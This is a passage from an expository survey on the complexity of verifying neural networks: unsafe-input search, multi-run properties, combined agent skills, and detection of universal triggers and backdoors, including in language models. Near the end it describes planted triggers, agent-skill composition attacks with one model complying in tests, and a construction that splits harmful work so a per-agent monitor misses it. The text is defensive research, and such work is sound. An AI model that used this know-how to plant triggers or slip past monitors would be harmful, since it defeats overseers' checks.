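An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder. They proved a version of the problem PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and every level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists expect it to be larger. Alsmann and colleagues trace the increase to the way the problem is stated. Two conditions have to hold together:

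- The safety condition can refer to individual bits, such as "the last bits of these two outputs are equal".
- The number of bits is part of the instance, written as an ordinary number. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but each input value then has a million bits.

An unsafe input can then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Alsmann and colleagues prove that this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. Their algorithm reads the bits of inputs and outputs one at a time and stores little more than the carries, as in addition by hand, so it never has to store an entire number. With an unrestricted exponent, adding two numbers may require shifting one by an exponential number of places, and the exact complexity is known only to lie between PSPACE and NEXPTIME.

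For a network already stored in, say, an 8-bit format, the problem is NP-complete even with conditions on individual bits, so the PSPACE result matters little to a tester who knows the hardware's word length.

### Texts of limited and unlimited length

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the obvious way to limit its size is to limit its length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token texts, which take about a month to test at a thousand per second. Testing all three-token texts at the same rate would take about 4,000 years, and there are about 10^47 ten-token texts.

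The coloured Clique problem suggests that limiting the search to short inputs does not give a fixed-parameter algorithm. A model can treat the first token as the name of a person in red, the second as the name of a person in green, and so on, and give an unsafe output exactly when they all know one another. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can check this because its attention mechanism compares every pair of positions. Finding an unsafe text of k tokens is therefore at least as hard as finding k people, one of each colour, who all know one another.

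A transformer encoder reads a whole text and computes a result from it, such as whether the text is spam. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to decide whether any text makes an encoder give a particular output. If that output is unsafe, this is the reachability problem for texts.

If the input can be any length, the problem is undecidable. The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which each token is a tile and a text lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Rules limit which tiles can be side by side and which can be one above the other, and the first and last tiles are given. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a triangle of some size obeys them.

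An encoder can check a proposed triangle of tiles. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the text. One attention head then reads the next tile in the text, and another reads the tile directly below. In a text of six tiles, for example, the second tile begins the second row, with the third tile beside it and the fourth below it. The encoder gives the unsafe output only if every pair of neighbouring tiles satisfies the puzzle's rules, so an unsafe text exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

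Limiting the input to n tokens makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit adds n to the instance size, and NEXPTIME-complete if it adds only the number of digits in n. The NP-complete version is usually more relevant for a model with a known context window (the longest text it can read), because a tester can feasibly run the model on a text of that length.

Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable, even without a limit on length. An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a tester could cut parts of a very long text without changing the output. Sälzer and colleagues show that if the encoder marks positions with a repeating pattern, as many models do, any encoder with an unsafe text has one of at most exponential length, which places the problem in NEXPTIME. They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the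 encoder can mark positions in any way.

These results apply less directly to current chat models, most of which generate text with a decoder. The hardness proofs also use attention that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proofs hold for softmax, the smoother version in common use. The undecidability result does not apply to deployed models because they have a context window and fixed precision, but there are still far too many possible texts to test them all.

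### Searching for neurons instead of inputs

With full access to a model, an auditor could look for the few neurons that produce a behaviour instead of the inputs that trigger it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies this search in networks without attention. The problems it covers include finding a small set of neurons that is sufficient for a behaviour on its own, and finding a small set whose removal stops the behaviour.

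Many of these problems are NP-hard, and some are hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues consider limits on the depth, width, number of inputs and outputs, and weight size of both the model and the set of neurons. Many of the searches remain W[1]-hard under such limits. These results show that looking inside the model does not avoid the difficulty in general, though they prove nothing about input triggers.

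It is easier to find a set that triggers the behaviour if it doesn't have to be the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons quasi-minimal if it produces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal stops it, and they give efficient algorithms for finding such sets. The corresponding search for inputs is also easy once a tester has a safe input and an unsafe one. If the two inputs differ in 1,000 features, the tester can put those features in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where switching one more feature to its value in the unsafe input makes the output unsafe. This takes about ten runs of the model. Undoing the last change makes the output safe again, but the full set of changes may include hundreds of features and be far larger than the smallest trigger.

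### The sizes compared

The table covers the search for any unsafe input, without a bound k on the number of changes. The last column gives the assumption under which no faster algorithm of the stated kind exists.

| Size kept small or fixed | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLU units r | fixed-parameter tractable: at most 2^r linear programs | none needed |
| Number of yes/no features d | fixed-parameter tractable: 2^d model runs | none needed |
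| Number of real-valued inputs d, for a fixed number of layers l | about n^((l−1)d) regions; W[l − 1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[l − 1] |
| The same | no running time f(d) · N^o(d) | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Number of layers alone | NP-hard with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP |
| Number of layers l, with one real-valued input | no running time f(l) · N^o(l) | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Units per layer | NP-complete with four units and four inputs | P ≠ NP |
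| Bits per number | NP-complete for linear safety conditions | P ≠ NP |
| Text length, with the limit counted at full value | NP-complete for encoders | P ≠ NP |
| Bits per number, with texts of any length | decidable; NEXPTIME-hard if positions can be marked in any way | none needed |

The table does not include the number of weights, the most commonly quoted measure of a model's size. This number roughly determines how much computation one model run takes. It also limits how many ReLU units can affect the result, since a unit with no incoming weights has a constant output. A network with very few weights is therefore easy to search, but for a model with billions of weights the limit is too high to be useful.

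The number of weights does not determine how hard the search is. Three models with 11,000 weights each, not counting constants, illustrate this. For a perceptron with 11,000 yes/no features, finding the smallest trigger takes little more than sorting. A network with one real-valued input and 5,500 hidden units has at most 5,501 intervals to check. A network with ten real-valued inputs and 1,000 hidden units has up to about 2.7 × 10^23 regions to check.

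A particular network may need far less work than this maximum. According to Bournez and colleagues, the work exact solvers do in practice depends mainly on the number of unstable units, which are those that can be either active or inactive within the permitted region. If quick bounds show that all but 20 units keep the same state throughout the region, about a million linear programs are enough, however many weights the network has.

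## Sets of several whole inputs

Some failures involve several whole inputs. Two loan applications may together show that a model treats applicants unfairly, although each decision looks reasonable by itself. An assistant may do harm only after it reads three particular documents in one session. A tester may also want k test inputs such that every faulty version of a model fails at least one of them. Each case requires finding k whole inputs, but the three searches differ in difficulty.

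### Rules that compare several runs

The two-unit network from the reachability example computes y = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1.5) for x between 0 and 3. Suppose x is a risk factor and y is a risk score, which must never fall when x rises. The score is 0.5 at x = 1.5 and 0 at x = 2, so the two inputs together break the rule, although neither score is unsafe by itself.

A rule is a k-safety property if k runs are always enough to show a violation. Monotonicity, the rule in this example, is a 2-safety property, and *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) uses it to show how a verifier can check two runs of an ordinary program together. Wurm studies three such rules for neural networks:

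- Monotonicity: if one chosen feature rises and the others stay the same, no output falls.
- Counterfactual fairness: the decision stays the same if a protected feature, such as sex, switches to its other value.
- Non-interference: two inputs with the same public features get the same output, whatever their secret features are.

A verifier can check a rule of this kind by treating two copies of the network as one larger network, with x as the input to one copy and x′ as the input to the other. Linear inequalities relate the two inputs (x ≤ x′) and describe a violation (y > y′). *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses this construction so that an existing verifier for single inputs can handle pairs. In the example, each copy has four activation patterns, so the pair has 16. If x activates only the first unit and x′ activates both, the score falls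 by (x − 1) − (2 − x′) = x + x′ − 3. The largest fall is 1.5, from x = 1.5 to x′ = 3.

Adding a second copy of the model still leaves a single "for all" in the rule, because "for every x and every x′" means the same as "for every pair (x, x′)". The values inside the copies need no quantifier of their own, because the inputs determine them. A violating pair is a short proof that the rule fails, and it can be checked by running the model twice. All three rules are therefore in coNP, and the same argument works for k copies.

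A rule such as "every rejected applicant could get a loan by changing some of the features under their control" has a "for all" followed by a "there is". This is the reverse of the Sigma-2 form and also belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. To refute the rule, an auditor has to show that there is a rejected applicant for whom every such change fails, and a fixed number of model runs can't generally show this.

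Wurm proves that monotonicity, counterfactual fairness and non-interference are all coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The monotonicity proof starts from the 3-SAT network, whose output counts satisfied clauses. For a formula with m clauses, an extra unit computes g = max(0, count − m + 1), which is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 everywhere if the formula has none. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and changes the output to max(0, g − t). In the three-clause formula, the assignment (1, 0, 0) makes g equal to 1, so raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 and breaks monotonicity. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0, so the network is monotone. For non-interference, Wurm makes every input secret, so the property holds exactly when g is constant. Wurm notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established the monotonicity result.

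Searching for pairs of inputs is in the same complexity class as searching for single inputs, but it can take far longer. One of the aircraft networks with 300 ReLU units has about 2 × 10^90 activation patterns, and two copies of it, one for each input, have about 4 × 10^180. Developers can avoid the monotonicity check by making the network monotone by design, for example by allowing no negative weights on any path from the risk factor to the score.

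### How far verifiers get with pairs

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on global robustness, which requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most ε in every feature, a chosen output differs by at most δ.

A verifier that bounds the two runs separately loses a lot of information. Suppose that the sum entering a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3 in each run, and that the two sums differ by at most 0.1. Each output lies between 0 and 3, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 3. But a ReLU unit never increases the difference between two inputs, so the true difference is at most 0.1. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) makes this criticism of an earlier method, which turned a rule about k runs into k independent problems to save time.

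An existing method, RaVeN, follows the differences between the runs through the network and computes approximate bounds on them. Fukuda and colleagues' method, SABRE, runs RaVeN first. If the bounds are too loose to prove the rule, SABRE picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the difference between the runs at that unit is positive or negative. It then computes new bounds for each case and splits again if necessary.

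| Network's task | Units | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Further problems solved by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| Small colour photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

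The two methods together solved 319 of 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours per problem. For the digits and the colour photographs, both inputs also had to stay close to the same starting image, with a limit of 12/256 or less on the change to each pixel, so a proof in these cases covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, despite the name "global".

On the aircraft network, SABRE solved 67 problems that RaVeN could not, while two methods that split on whether a unit is active in one of the runs solved 12 and 9. On the colour photographs, those two methods solved 28 and 31, and SABRE solved 23. SABRE is also incomplete, meaning it may never prove some true rules. Even after it fixes the sign of the difference at a unit, the unit can still be active or inactive in each run, and the bounds remain approximate.

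SABRE also solved fewer problems when more units were unstable. In two copies of the fully connected digit network, an average of 17 of the 2,068 units were unstable when the two images could differ in an eighth of the pixels, and SABRE solved 41 problems. When the images could differ in all of the pixels, an average of 406 units were unstable and SABRE solved 24 problems.

### Items that are harmful only together

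Suppose an assistant can retrieve any of 1,000 documents, and a tester wants to find at most k that together cause an unsafe output. This is the general trigger problem with documents as the elements, so the hardness results for features apply. However, the hitting-set network was hard to search only when each unit took many features as input. A reduction from Clique gives a network that is hard to search even though each unit takes only two items as input. This textbook reduction is an illustration, not a finding about any deployed model.

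The network has one yes/no input per person in the Clique problem, which stands for one document. For each pair u and v who know each other, a ReLU unit computes

max(0, u + v − 1),

which is 1 if both documents are present and 0 otherwise. The output is the number of active units, and an output of at least k(k − 1)/2 is unsafe.

In an example with five documents and the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–5 and 2–4, the network has six units. For k = 3, an output of 3 or more is unsafe.

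| Active units | Sets of three documents |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 5} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5} |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} |

Only documents 2, 3 and 4 are harmful together, and they are the only three with every pair on the list. In general, a set of k documents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and a smaller set contains fewer. A set of at most k documents therefore activates k(k − 1)/2 units only if it has exactly k documents and every pair is on the list, which makes it a clique. Conversely, every clique of size k activates that many units.

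Since k stays the same in the translation, a fixed-parameter algorithm for this search would also solve Clique. The search is therefore W[1]-hard in k, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm runs in time f(k) · n^o(k). The proof needs the size bound. Documents 1, 2, 4 and 5 activate four units although no three of them form a clique, and without the bound a tester could choose every document.

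In a hitting-set network, every condition has to hold, so an unmet condition with three features leaves only those three features to choose from at the next step. In the Clique network, only k(k − 1)/2 of possibly thousands of units have to be active. An inactive unit doesn't narrow the choice, because the trigger may not involve it.

Testing smaller sets doesn't help if the tester sees only "safe" or "unsafe", because every set with fewer than k documents is safe. With 1,000 documents and k = 5, a tester could run all 41 billion sets of four, find nothing, and still have 8.25 trillion sets of five to try. A tester who sees the output itself can recover the whole list of pairs by testing each of the 499,500 possible pairs, but finding a clique in that list is still hard.

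### Capabilities that combine

Similar combinations arise among an AI agent's tools. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes an agent by its capabilities and by rules such as "u₁ and u₂ together give f". If f is forbidden, an agent with either u₁ or u₂ alone is safe, but an agent with both is not. Spera says that this kind of failure has been familiar in computer security for decades and that the example is deliberately minimal. Of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they cause harm.

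Spera's rules never contain "not", so adding a capability cannot make an unsafe set safe. A program can check any one set quickly by applying the rules until nothing new appears. It can also decide in polynomial time whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe, by checking the set itself and then each set with one member removed. Spera claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which cannot be right unless P = NP.

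Finding the smallest unsafe set in a large pool is hard, because the rules can encode Hitting Set. Spera proposes listing all minimal unsafe sets once, in advance, and comparing every new combination of agents with the list. The list can be enormous. If harm requires one tool from each of 20 separate groups of three, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, minimal unsafe sets.

Checking every pair is feasible. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for AI agents, from a public registry. A scanner looked for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and for ten forbidden combinations of them. It found no forbidden combination in 651 of the skills individually, but flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of the 211,575 pairs they form. Wang and colleagues had people review a sample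 of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, and estimated that most matches were false alarms and 18.2% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

This search would stay easy for larger k because the scanner treats skills with the same capabilities as interchangeable, and eight capabilities allow at most 256 profiles, however many skills the registry holds. The Clique network has no such small summary of each document.

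A flagged pair also doesn't cause harm by itself. Wang and colleagues directly asked agents with flagged pairs installed to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the model's tendency to comply with the request mattered more than which pair was installed. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports a stronger effect from combining skills. In its sandbox tests, attacks almost never succeeded with isolated skills but succeeded more than 33% of the time with combined ones.

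Several agents can also each carry out part of a harmful computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* describes a construction in which several agents each run one harmless program and send the results to another agent, whose program combines them into the dangerous computation. A monitor attached to one agent has access only to that agent's program. Approving each agent's behaviour separately therefore isn't enough, because two behaviours that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

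### Test inputs that expose every faulty model

A tester may want at most k test inputs such that every faulty model in a known class answers at least one wrongly. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies the same mathematical problem for a teacher who shows a learner labelled examples until only one concept in a known class fits them all. If the correct model is the concept to be taught and the faulty models are the other concepts in the class, the teacher's examples are a test set that catches every faulty model.

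Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest such set is equivalent to Set Cover, where each possible input covers the faulty models that answer it differently from the correct model. The problem is therefore NP-hard, and the greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set. This factor can be modest in special cases. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) bounds it by log(|A| − 1) for teaching a simple agent by demonstration, where |A| is the number of actions the agent can choose from. The bound holds because one demonstration covers at most |A| − 1 items.

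The number of tests depends heavily on the class of faults. Suppose that the correct model blocks a request exactly when features a, b and c are all on, and that every faulty model has a rule of the same form with a different set of required features. With 1,000 features, there are 2^1000 such rules, but four tests are enough:

1. Switch on a, b and c and nothing else. The correct model blocks the request, and any model that requires another feature lets it through.
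2. Switch off a, b and c one at a time, with the other two left on. The correct model lets all three requests through. A model that passed the first test but doesn't require one of these features blocks the request without it.

Goldman and Kearns prove that r + 1 tests are necessary and sufficient for a rule with r required features out of n, if r is less than n.

At the other extreme, suppose that the correct model is safe on every input, and that for each input there is one faulty model that is unsafe only on that input. Each test then catches only one faulty model, so with 20 yes/no features the tester needs all 1,048,576 inputs. Goldman and Kearns use such a class to show that the smallest set may need as many examples as there are other concepts in the class, though never more. A tester can therefore rely on a short test set to catch every faulty model only with good reason to believe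 that faults have a restricted form.

The equivalence with Set Cover also assumes an explicit list of the faulty models. A class of neural networks usually has a short description, such as "all networks of this shape with 8-bit weights", but far too many members to list. Goldman and Kearns left the complexity of this version as a research question. The problem is to decide whether there is a test set such that every faulty model fails at least one of the tests. This is in Sigma-2 if a program can quickly run each model and recognise the faulty ones. The monotonicity check had a single quantifier over all k inputs, whereas this problem has a second quantifier, over models, after the one over inputs.

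### Catching as many faults as possible

If k tests can't catch every fault on a list, the tester can try to catch as many as possible. The greedy method, stopped after k tests, always catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number that the best k tests would catch. The guarantee comes from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues, for which Spera lists three conditions. In terms of tests, they are:

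- An empty test set catches nothing.
- Adding a test never reduces the number of faults caught.
- Returns diminish: a test adds at most as many new faults to a large test set as to any smaller set contained in it.

The 63% comes from the same argument as the greedy bound for triggers. If the best k tests catch N faults, each greedy step shrinks the gap between N and the number of faults caught so far to at most (1 − 1/k) times its previous size. After k steps, the gap is at most N(1 − 1/k)^k, which is less than N/e, or about 37% of N.

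In the earlier example of the greedy method, the 14 conditions can stand for faults and the five features for tests. For k = 2, the greedy method picks tests C and D, which catch 12 faults, while A and B catch all 14. The greedy method therefore catches 86% of the maximum, and the proof guarantees at least 75% for k = 2.

The guarantee compares the greedy method only with the best k tests, and it covers only the faults on the tester's list. If the best 100 tests catch 10% of those faults, the greedy method may catch as few as 6.3%. The tester must also know which faults each test catches, for instance by running every candidate test on every faulty model.

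Diminishing returns hold when tests catch faults separately, but not when items do harm together. In the five-document network, adding document 3 to an empty set activates no units, while adding it to documents 2 and 4 activates two. Spera nevertheless claims that the 63% guarantee applies to choosing capabilities that unlock as many others as possible. Spera's three-capability example contradicts this, because u₁ and u₂ give one capability each on their own and three together.

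The greedy method can do very badly in such cases. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlock 1,000 further capabilities but neither unlocks anything alone, and two other tools unlock one capability each. With k = 2, the greedy method picks the two other tools and gets four capabilities, when u₁ and u₂ would have given 1,002.

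## One trigger that works on every input

Suppose a payment model lets through any request whose reference line contains the code QX7, regardless of the sender or amount. The code is a universal trigger, and anyone who knows it can use it on any request. A change tailored to one input is less useful to an attacker. Flipping two features may get one fraudulent request through but not the next, so the attacker has to search again for each request.

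Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier misclassify most photographs. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not fool the classifier on an image, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then brings the pattern back within a size limit. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, while the largest value in a photograph averages about 250. They made one pattern for each of six networks, none of which had a planted backdoor. Each pattern changed its network's answers on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 test photographs.

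Retraining can weaken such patterns. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) retrained seven networks to rely less on a few dominant features. The average success rate of patterns designed to produce a chosen answer fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two percentage points. The tests covered only particular attacks, so other patterns may still work.

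These problems differ in the order of "there is" and "for every". In the table, x is an input and t is a trigger or a change.

| Problem | Form | Difficulty for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored change | for this x, there is a t that works | NP-complete |
| Every input is vulnerable | for every x, there is a t that works | second level, exact difficulty open |
| Universal trigger | there is a t that works for every x | Sigma-2-complete for a finite alphabet at a fixed location |
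| Universal perturbation | there is a t that works for most x | a random sample can check a proposed t |

A proposed trigger is much easier to check if it only has to work on most inputs instead of all of them. Testing a pattern on a few thousand random images gives a good estimate of how often it works, but cannot establish that it works on every image.

### Why detection is on the second level

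In a preprint dated 25 September 2026, Wurm proves that detecting universal triggers is Sigma-2-complete for ReLU networks if the trigger has a fixed location and a finite set of permitted values.

The problem is in Sigma-2 because a trigger made of permitted values is short enough to write down, and checking that it works on every input is an ordinary verification problem, which is in coNP.

The hardness proof starts from a standard Sigma-2-complete problem. Given a formula whose variables are split into two groups, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group leaves at least one clause false for every setting of the second. Wurm uses the 3-SAT network to count the formula's satisfied clauses. The first group of variables becomes the trigger's positions, and the second becomes the rest of the input. The target output is now a count below m − ½, where m is the number of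 clauses, because the trigger has to keep the formula false.

Take these three clauses, with a and b as the trigger's positions and c as the rest of the input:

- a or b or c
- not a or b or not c
- not a or b or c

A count below 2.5 is unsafe.

| Trigger (a, b) | Count if c = 0 | Count if c = 1 | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | c = 0 only |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | no input |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | every input |
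| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | no input |

When a is on and b is off, the second clause holds only if c is 0 and the third only if c is 1, so one of them always fails. The trigger also works when c is between 0 and 1, because rounding c never lowers the count. In general, a universal trigger exists exactly when the answer to the question about the formula is yes.

The theorem implies that, unless NP = coNP, no proof system gives a short, checkable proof for every network that has a universal trigger, and none does so for every network that lacks one.

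Even a perfect verifier would not make detection easy. A tester with a verifier that instantly answers any verification question can still ask only polynomially many questions in polynomial time. If that were always enough to detect a trigger, every problem in Sigma-2 could be solved in the same way, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with such a verifier. Asking about one candidate at a time is too slow, since a trigger with 50 yes/no positions has about 10^15 possible settings. The theorem also covers questions that deal with many candidates at once.

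The proof is short and relies only on the 3-SAT network and the known hardness of the formula problem. Wurm states that he used a language model to help propose definitions and draft arguments for the paper, and that he checked every proof himself.

### Triggers with in-between values

The proof depends on the finite alphabet. Suppose the third clause is "not a or not b or c", as in the formula from the reachability section. For each of the four settings of a and b, some value of c now satisfies all three clauses, so no universal trigger made of zeros and ones exists.

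At a = b = ½, however, the network gives the value 0 to a, b and their negations. The first and third clauses then depend only on c, and the second only on "not c". Since c and "not c" cannot both count as true, the count is at most 2 for every c. So a trigger exists if its values can be any real numbers, even though the answer to the question about the formula is no. Wurm shows the same failure with a one-variable formula. The real-valued problem is still in Sigma-2, but nobody has proved that it is equally hard.

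This matters for methods that reconstruct triggers with gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each trigger value, so the search needs values that can vary continuously. Wurm suggests that such a search can end at values no real trigger could have, and that this may be why these methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. He does not test this on trained networks.

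The idea seems more plausible for text than for images, because no token lies halfway between two words, while a grey pixel lies between black and white. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 128 gives the literal a value of only 0.004 and its negation a value of 0, so a printable patch could come very close to the in-between state. The problem is still hard with finer pixel values, because a network can treat every pixel up to 127 as false and every pixel from 128 as true, and the proof then works as before.

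### What a small trigger changes

There are g^k possible triggers that fill k fixed positions from an alphabet of g values. If the trigger may use any k of n positions, there are C(n, k) · g^k candidates. When k and g are constant, this total is polynomial in n, so a tester can run a verifier once on each candidate.

The problem then drops from Sigma-2 to coNP, because the absence of a trigger has a short proof: a list that gives, for each candidate, one input on which it fails. For the formula with no trigger made of zeros and ones, the list has four entries:

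| Trigger (a, b) | Fails at |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | c = 1 |
| 0, 1 | c = 0 |
| 1, 0 | c = 0 |
| 1, 1 | c = 1 |

Anyone can check the list by running the network four times. Once someone has found the failing inputs, the absence of a small universal trigger is easy to prove, unlike the absence of unsafe inputs.

A polynomial-time search can still take too long to be practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token triggers, and checking them all at one per second would take about four million years. A 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels with 256 levels each has about 4.7 × 10^21 possible settings.

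A tester can reduce the computation in each check by using a random sample instead of every input. A trigger that works on every input also works on the whole sample, so if no candidate passes the sample, no universal trigger exists. A candidate that passes might still fail on other inputs, but a moderate sample makes a high failure rate unlikely. If a trigger works on less than 90% of inputs, it passes a sample of 352 with probability below 0.9^352, or about 8 × 10^−17. Even among 1.25 × 10^14 candidates, the chance that any such trigger passes is below 1%. Each check then takes at most 352 model runs instead of a verification over every input, but the tester still has to search through the candidates.

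### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, combined a sample of this kind with a gradient search to detect backdoors in image classifiers. If someone has planted a small patch that makes a face-recognition model answer "Bill Gates", a few pixels are enough to turn any face into that answer. Turning every face into some other person should take a much larger patch. The detector works as follows:

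1. For each possible answer, use gradients to look for the smallest patch that produces this answer on more than 99% of a set of clean images. Pixels of the patch may be partly transparent, so the search can vary them continuously.
2. Measure each patch by adding up how opaque its pixels are.
3. Flag any answer whose patch is smaller than the median patch by more than about three times the median deviation.

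The detector flagged all six backdoored models in the experiments and none of their six clean counterparts. In two of the backdoored models, it also flagged answers the attacker had not targeted, 23 in one model and 1 in the other. The full search took 5.2 hours for a model with 1,283 possible answers, and dropping unpromising answers early cut this to 1.3 hours.

The reconstructed patches often differed from the planted ones. In one model, a planted square of 576 pixels was reconstructed with a size of 171. In another, a planted square of 3,481 pixels was reconstructed with a size of 311 and in a different place. The reconstructed patches still worked on more than 97.5% of images, so the mismatch does not mean they were artefacts. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that the search favours small patches and that the models learned the planted pattern imperfectly. This is enough to explain the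 mismatch in these models without the in-between values Wurm describes.

A clean result does not prove that a model is safe. The gradient search can miss a small patch, the comparison with the median depends on most answers being uninfected, and cryptographic constructions can hide a trigger from every efficient test.

Reconstructing triggers in this way is now called trigger inversion. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review a research programme that a US intelligence agency started in 2019. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it needs a lot of computation. They also describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger but that come from misleading shortcuts in ordinary training data. Finding a universal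 trigger therefore does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

### Certifying that no patch works

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to show that a network has no trigger of a given size. They count a patch as a trigger even if it works on only, say, 90% of images, because planted backdoors rarely work every time. The patch must be at the same position in every image.

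The first part of their method takes a few images and checks whether any single patch makes the network give the target answer on all of them. It lets the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 patch take any value between black and white and computes linear bounds on the network's outputs, as Fast-Lin does, which avoids trying all 4.7 × 10^21 settings of the patch. For each image, the bounds give conditions that a working patch must meet. If the conditions for different images contradict each other at every patch position, no patch works on all of the images. Otherwise, the method searches for an actual patch and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

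The second part repeats this on many random sets of five images. If some patch worked on 90% of images, it would work on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9^5, or 59%, so at most 41% of the sets could have no working patch. If the first part shows that significantly more than 41% of the sets have no working patch, a statistical test rules out a patch that works on 90% of images. For one small network, the test needed 95 sets when the target answer was the digit 0 and 188 when it was the digit 2.

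Pham and Sun tested the first part on 51 networks that recognise handwritten digits, using 100 images and each of the ten digits as the target. In 455 of the 510 cases, including all those for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, it showed that no 3 × 3 patch works on all the images used. This is much weaker than ruling out every patch with a 90% success rate.

They ran the full statistical test on six small networks, the largest with five hidden layers of 50 units. With sets of five images and a success rate of 90%, the test certified all ten target digits for three networks and nine of the ten for a fourth. This took about half an hour for the smallest ReLU network and almost eight hours for the fourth. On one of the remaining two networks, the test reached the ten-hour limit in every setting. On the last, which they had trained on clean data, the method found patches with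 a success rate of at least 80% for two target digits.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data with a planted white square. The planted attack worked well enough to test in 33 of them, and in all 33 the method recovered the exact square, taking 50 seconds on average. This was easier than a real investigation because they had kept only images on which the square worked.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out fast methods that are always right and always reach an answer. The certificates depend on the assumed size of the patch. If the real trigger has an unknown shape, a tester can assume a square large enough to cover it, but the bounds become looser and the method is more likely to return "unknown". The method does not cover triggers that take a different form in each image.

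### Searching for trigger phrases

Some recent methods for language models search the tokens directly. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that begins with single tokens and builds longer phrases from the most promising candidates. If a search for three-token phrases keeps 100 candidates at each length and tries adding every token to each, it tests about ten million candidates instead of all 1.25 × 10^14 possible phrases.

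The saving in computation depends on whether part of a trigger has some effect on its own. According to the paper, a search with too short a length limit may find only part of the trigger, which can be enough to detect the backdoor. But if the first two tokens have no effect without the third, as in the payment example with three features, the search has no basis for keeping them. The search also has to disregard words that legitimately affect the answer. "Awful" makes a film review look negative in a clean model too, so the method penalises tokens strongly associated with the target answer on their own.

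*CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several inversion methods on small language models, including versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. Its discrete search was by far the best at recovering the planted triggers, especially the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Some of the other methods did well on a one-token trigger in certain settings. These results fit Wurm's advice to search over values that a real trigger can have, although the methods also differ in other ways.

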